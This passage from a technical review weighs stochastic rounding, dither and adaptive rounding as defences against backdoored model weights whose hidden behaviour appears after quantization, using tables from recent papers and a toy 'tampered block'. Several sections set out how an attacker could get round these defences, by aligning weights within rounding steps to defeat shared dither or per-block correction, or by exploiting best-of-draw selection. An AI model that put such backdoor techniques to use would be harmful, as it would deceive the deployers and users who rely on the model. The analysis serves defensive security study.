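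The recent results for language models come from settings that differ from ordinary compression. *Draw Once* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. During training, the software repeatedly exported the weights to an 8-bit floating-point copy. The paper compared nearest rounding, stochastic rounding with new random numbers for every export, and "draw-once" rounding, which reuses the same random numbers for every export. The table shows average accuracy on logic puzzles over three training runs.

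| How the software sets scales | Rounding | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the largest weight | Nearest | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| From the largest weight | Stochastic, new draws | 40.2% | 58.9% |
| From the largest weight | Stochastic, one draw | 51.3% | 70.8% |
| Powers of two only | Nearest | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Powers of two only | Stochastic, new draws | 34.3% | 59.3% |
| Powers of two only | Stochastic, one draw | 53.7% | 71.6% |

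With ordinary scales, the drop was about 13 points with new draws and 1 to 3 with a single draw. The smaller drop is more relevant to someone who compresses a model once, because they also use a single draw. But these models kept training while the draw stayed fixed, so they could adapt to it, which a finished model cannot do. The failure of nearest rounding with power-of-two scales is probably also specific to training, where small updates can vanish.

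*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared stochastic and nearest rounding of activations at 4 bits. Stochastic rounding roughly doubled the squared error, as the arithmetic predicts, and did worse on every model and every random seed, both at predicting text and at retrieving items from earlier in the prompt. These results favour nearest rounding for a model nobody has tampered with, though weights, unlike activations, do not get new random numbers at every step.

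### Keeping the best draw

The best random draw for ResNet18 scored almost 11 points above nearest rounding, so a deployer has good reason to make many draws and keep the best. But this selection changes the probabilities that the security argument relies on, because the chosen model's rounding errors are no longer a fair sample.

The tampered toy block signals in 16% of stochastic draws. If the deployer makes five draws and keeps the one whose total is closest to the full-precision total of −0.08, the chance of a signal falls to about 0.1%, because at least one of the five is nearly always close. If the deployer instead keeps the draw that scores best on some benchmark, and the attacker has made the model score slightly higher when it signals, the chance rises to 58%, because one signalling draw among the five is enough.

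Closeness to the full-precision model is therefore a safer criterion than accuracy, but it helps only on the inputs that the deployer compares, and a secret trigger will not be among them. For a trigger fixed beforehand, choosing one of 100 draws can be as risky as having 100 deployers use one draw each. A fault that appears in 1% of draws could then appear in up to 63% of models chosen this way.

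### Quantizers that cancel their own errors

Nagel and colleagues traced the large differences between draws to the way errors in different weights interact. In one of their examples, the increase in a network's loss is proportional to

e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the rounding errors of two weights. If both weights lie 0.4 of a step above an allowed value, nearest rounding lowers both, which gives 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.48. Raising one and lowering the other gives 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.24 = 0.28, although one of the errors is larger. Stochastic rounding finds this better combination in 48% of draws, but it raises both weights in another 16%, which gives 1.08. Its average is 0.48, the same as nearest rounding.

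Their method, AdaRound, searches for good combinations directly. It treats each choice between up and down as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to keep a layer's outputs close to the originals on a small set of unlabelled samples, and gradually forces each one to 0 or 1. They used it to compress the weights of ResNet18 and ResNet50 to 4 bits and lost less than 1% in accuracy. VQRound, a later method that builds on AdaRound for language models, performs about as well as GPTQ at 4 bits. *Revisiting Adaptive Rounding with Vectorized Reparameterization for LLM Quantization* (2026) also reports that adding VQRound to GPTQ at 3 bits lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.43 on LLaMA-7B and 0.99 on LLaMA2-7B.

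GPTQ achieves much the same by adjusting later weights. *OJBKQ* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares it with nearest rounding and with two methods the paper introduces. The first rounds in sequence, much as GPTQ does. The second adds five random solutions to the sequential one for each column of weights and keeps whichever of the six changes the layer's outputs least. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for blocks of 128 weights (lower is better).

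| Model and bits | Full precision | Nearest | GPTQ | Sequential | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 4 bits | 6.13 | 8.53 | 6.54 | 6.52 | 6.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, 3 bits | 6.13 | About 2,000 | 8.35 | 8.19 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | 13.67 | 17.52 | 13.66 | 13.97 | 13.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | 13.67 | About 3,000 | 15.19 | 20.36 | 14.91 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.50 | 6.12 | 5.63 | 5.60 | 5.59 |
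| Mistral-7B, 3 bits | 5.50 | 14.88 | 6.27 | 6.06 | 6.03 |

Plain stochastic rounding at 4 bits has the same squared error as nearest rounding at about 3.5 bits, so its perplexity probably falls between the two figures in the "Nearest" column. For Llama-3-8B, that range runs from tolerable to useless. The loss relative to GPTQ is more than half a bit, because plain stochastic rounding also gives up GPTQ's error cancellation. But people who compress models on their own machines often use simple rounding, as Egashira and colleagues note, so the half bit is the right comparison for them.

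Random rounding and error cancellation can work together. In the tampered toy block with every input equal to 1, a simplified scheme that passes each rounding error in full to the next weight keeps the total at −0.08 before the last rounding. Stochastic rounding then brings the total to −0.10 in 80% of draws and to 0.00 in the rest. Neither exceeds zero, so the unit never signals, whereas it signals in 16% of draws without cancellation.

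The protection does not extend to other inputs. If the inputs alternate between +1 and −1, the errors that cancelled before reinforce one another, and the noise in the total is almost twice as large as under plain stochastic rounding. GPTQ's adjustments are more elaborate, but a trigger unlike any of the sample inputs poses the same risk.

Zhang and colleagues show, in their analysis of GPTQ, that if the sample inputs vary in only r independent directions, one version of the algorithm exactly cancels the errors of all but the last r weights, at least on those samples. This holds for stochastic rounding too, so the extra noise of random rounding affects the sample outputs only through those last r weights.

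They also find that stochastic rounding reduces the extra range needed when errors passed along push later weights beyond the largest allowed value. In the worst case for nearest rounding, this extra range grows with √N, where N is the number of weights feeding a unit, while under stochastic rounding it grows only with √(log N). For 4,096 weights, these factors are 64 and 2.9, before constants. *OptRot* (2025) describes a variant of GPTQ by QuIP's designers that limits the adjustments and rounds stochastically so that the adjusted weights stay on the grid with high probability. By Guo's result described earlier, subtractive dither also fits into such a scheme, where it would halve the average variance of each new error.

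Not every randomized quantizer has these properties. *OJBKQ* generates its random solutions with a rule heavily weighted towards the nearer value. With its sharpness parameter at 10, for instance, a weight 30% of the way up a step rounds up in only 1.8% of draws, so its average error is far from zero. The method uses randomness to search for a better fit, and most of the benefit comes from the first five candidates, with little further gain up to 50. Because it also keeps the deterministic solution whenever that one fits best, an attacker could predict much of the result.

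### Regenerating dither while the model runs

Stochastic rounding adds no work once the model is compressed, but with subtractive dither the computer has to regenerate the noise on every pass through the model.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness*, measured how much computation random numbers take on Google's TPU v5p chip. Generating one for each element took 120 to 133 more operations per element than nearest rounding, and the chip performed 14.3 trillion such operations a second. They were rounding gradients, which training software uses to adjust a model, but generating random numbers for dither would take the same work. Generating one for each of eight billion weights would take about 70 milliseconds per pass, while a chip that reads 2.8 terabytes a second from memory needs only about 1.5 milliseconds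 to read the 4-bit weights themselves.

A model answering one user makes a full pass for every token, so it would run dozens of times slower. A server handling a hundred users together can spread the same work over all of them. Taking four 7-bit numbers from each 32-bit random word, as Wang, Duan and colleagues do, would reduce the 70 milliseconds to less than 20. The deployer could also subtract the dither once, when loading the model, and keep the results at 16 bits. The download would stay small, but the model would again fill 16 gigabytes of memory.

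Sharing one dither value across a block of 64 weights would cut the generator's work to about a millisecond. The subtraction would also take less computation, since the computer can add up the block's inputs and multiply the sum by the shared value once. The effect of sharing on the noise depends on who set the weights. If they are spread evenly within their rounding steps, the errors of two weights with shared subtractive dither are uncorrelated on average. But an attacker could put all 64 at the same position within a step. Their errors would then be identical, and with equal inputs the noise in their sum would be eight times as large as with separate dither.

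With stochastic rounding, sharing random numbers between values also harms models without hidden behaviours. Wang, Duan and colleagues show that for evenly spread values each error has variance Δ²/6 and each pair that shares a random number has covariance Δ²/12, so half of each error's variance is common to the group. In a block of 64 with equal inputs, this makes the noise in the sum 5.7 times as large. When they trained a 12-layer language model with 8-bit gradients, the final loss was 4.929 with separate random numbers and 5.055 with shared ones, compared with 5.106 for nearest rounding and 4.892 for 16-bit training.

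They repaired the damage by computing each group's average error and subtracting its effect, which brought the loss to 4.919. A deployer could do the same for weights by storing one correction per block, but an attacker could get around it. Suppose half of a block's 64 weights lie a quarter of the way up their steps and half lie three quarters of the way up. After the correction, one half is always a quarter of a step too high and the other a quarter of a step too low, though which half is too high is random. An input of +1 for one half and −1 for the other then shifts the output by 16 steps, up or down, in every draw. With a separate random number for each weight and no correction, the shift would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 steps.

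### Hardware built for training

Chip makers have added stochastic rounding mainly for training. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors have instructions that round stochastically to several formats between 4 and 16 bits, but Wang, Duan and colleagues point out that software still has to supply the random bits. Graphcore's processors support stochastic rounding in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

The largest published test is in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its own 4-bit format. The company trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, with most of the heavy arithmetic at 4 bits. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for a model trained at 8 bits. Random rounding of the gradients was essential, and removing it made training worse. For weights and activations, NVIDIA recommends nearest rounding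 because random rounding increases their error.

*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) and *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) also use nearest rounding when the model computes its outputs and stochastic rounding for the gradients. In the first paper, a model with 1.3 billion weights reached a perplexity of 9.90 with stochastic rounding of the gradients and 10.02 without it, against 9.92 for 16-bit training. Training adds up gradients over many thousands of steps, so a small bias accumulates while noise that averages zero mostly cancels. Compression rounds each weight only once, so no later steps can cancel the error.

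A deployer does not need special hardware to use stochastic rounding for security. Rounding eight billion weights with 16 random bits each takes 16 gigabytes of random data. A cryptographic generator running at one gigabyte a second would produce this in 16 seconds, and this is needed only once per model.
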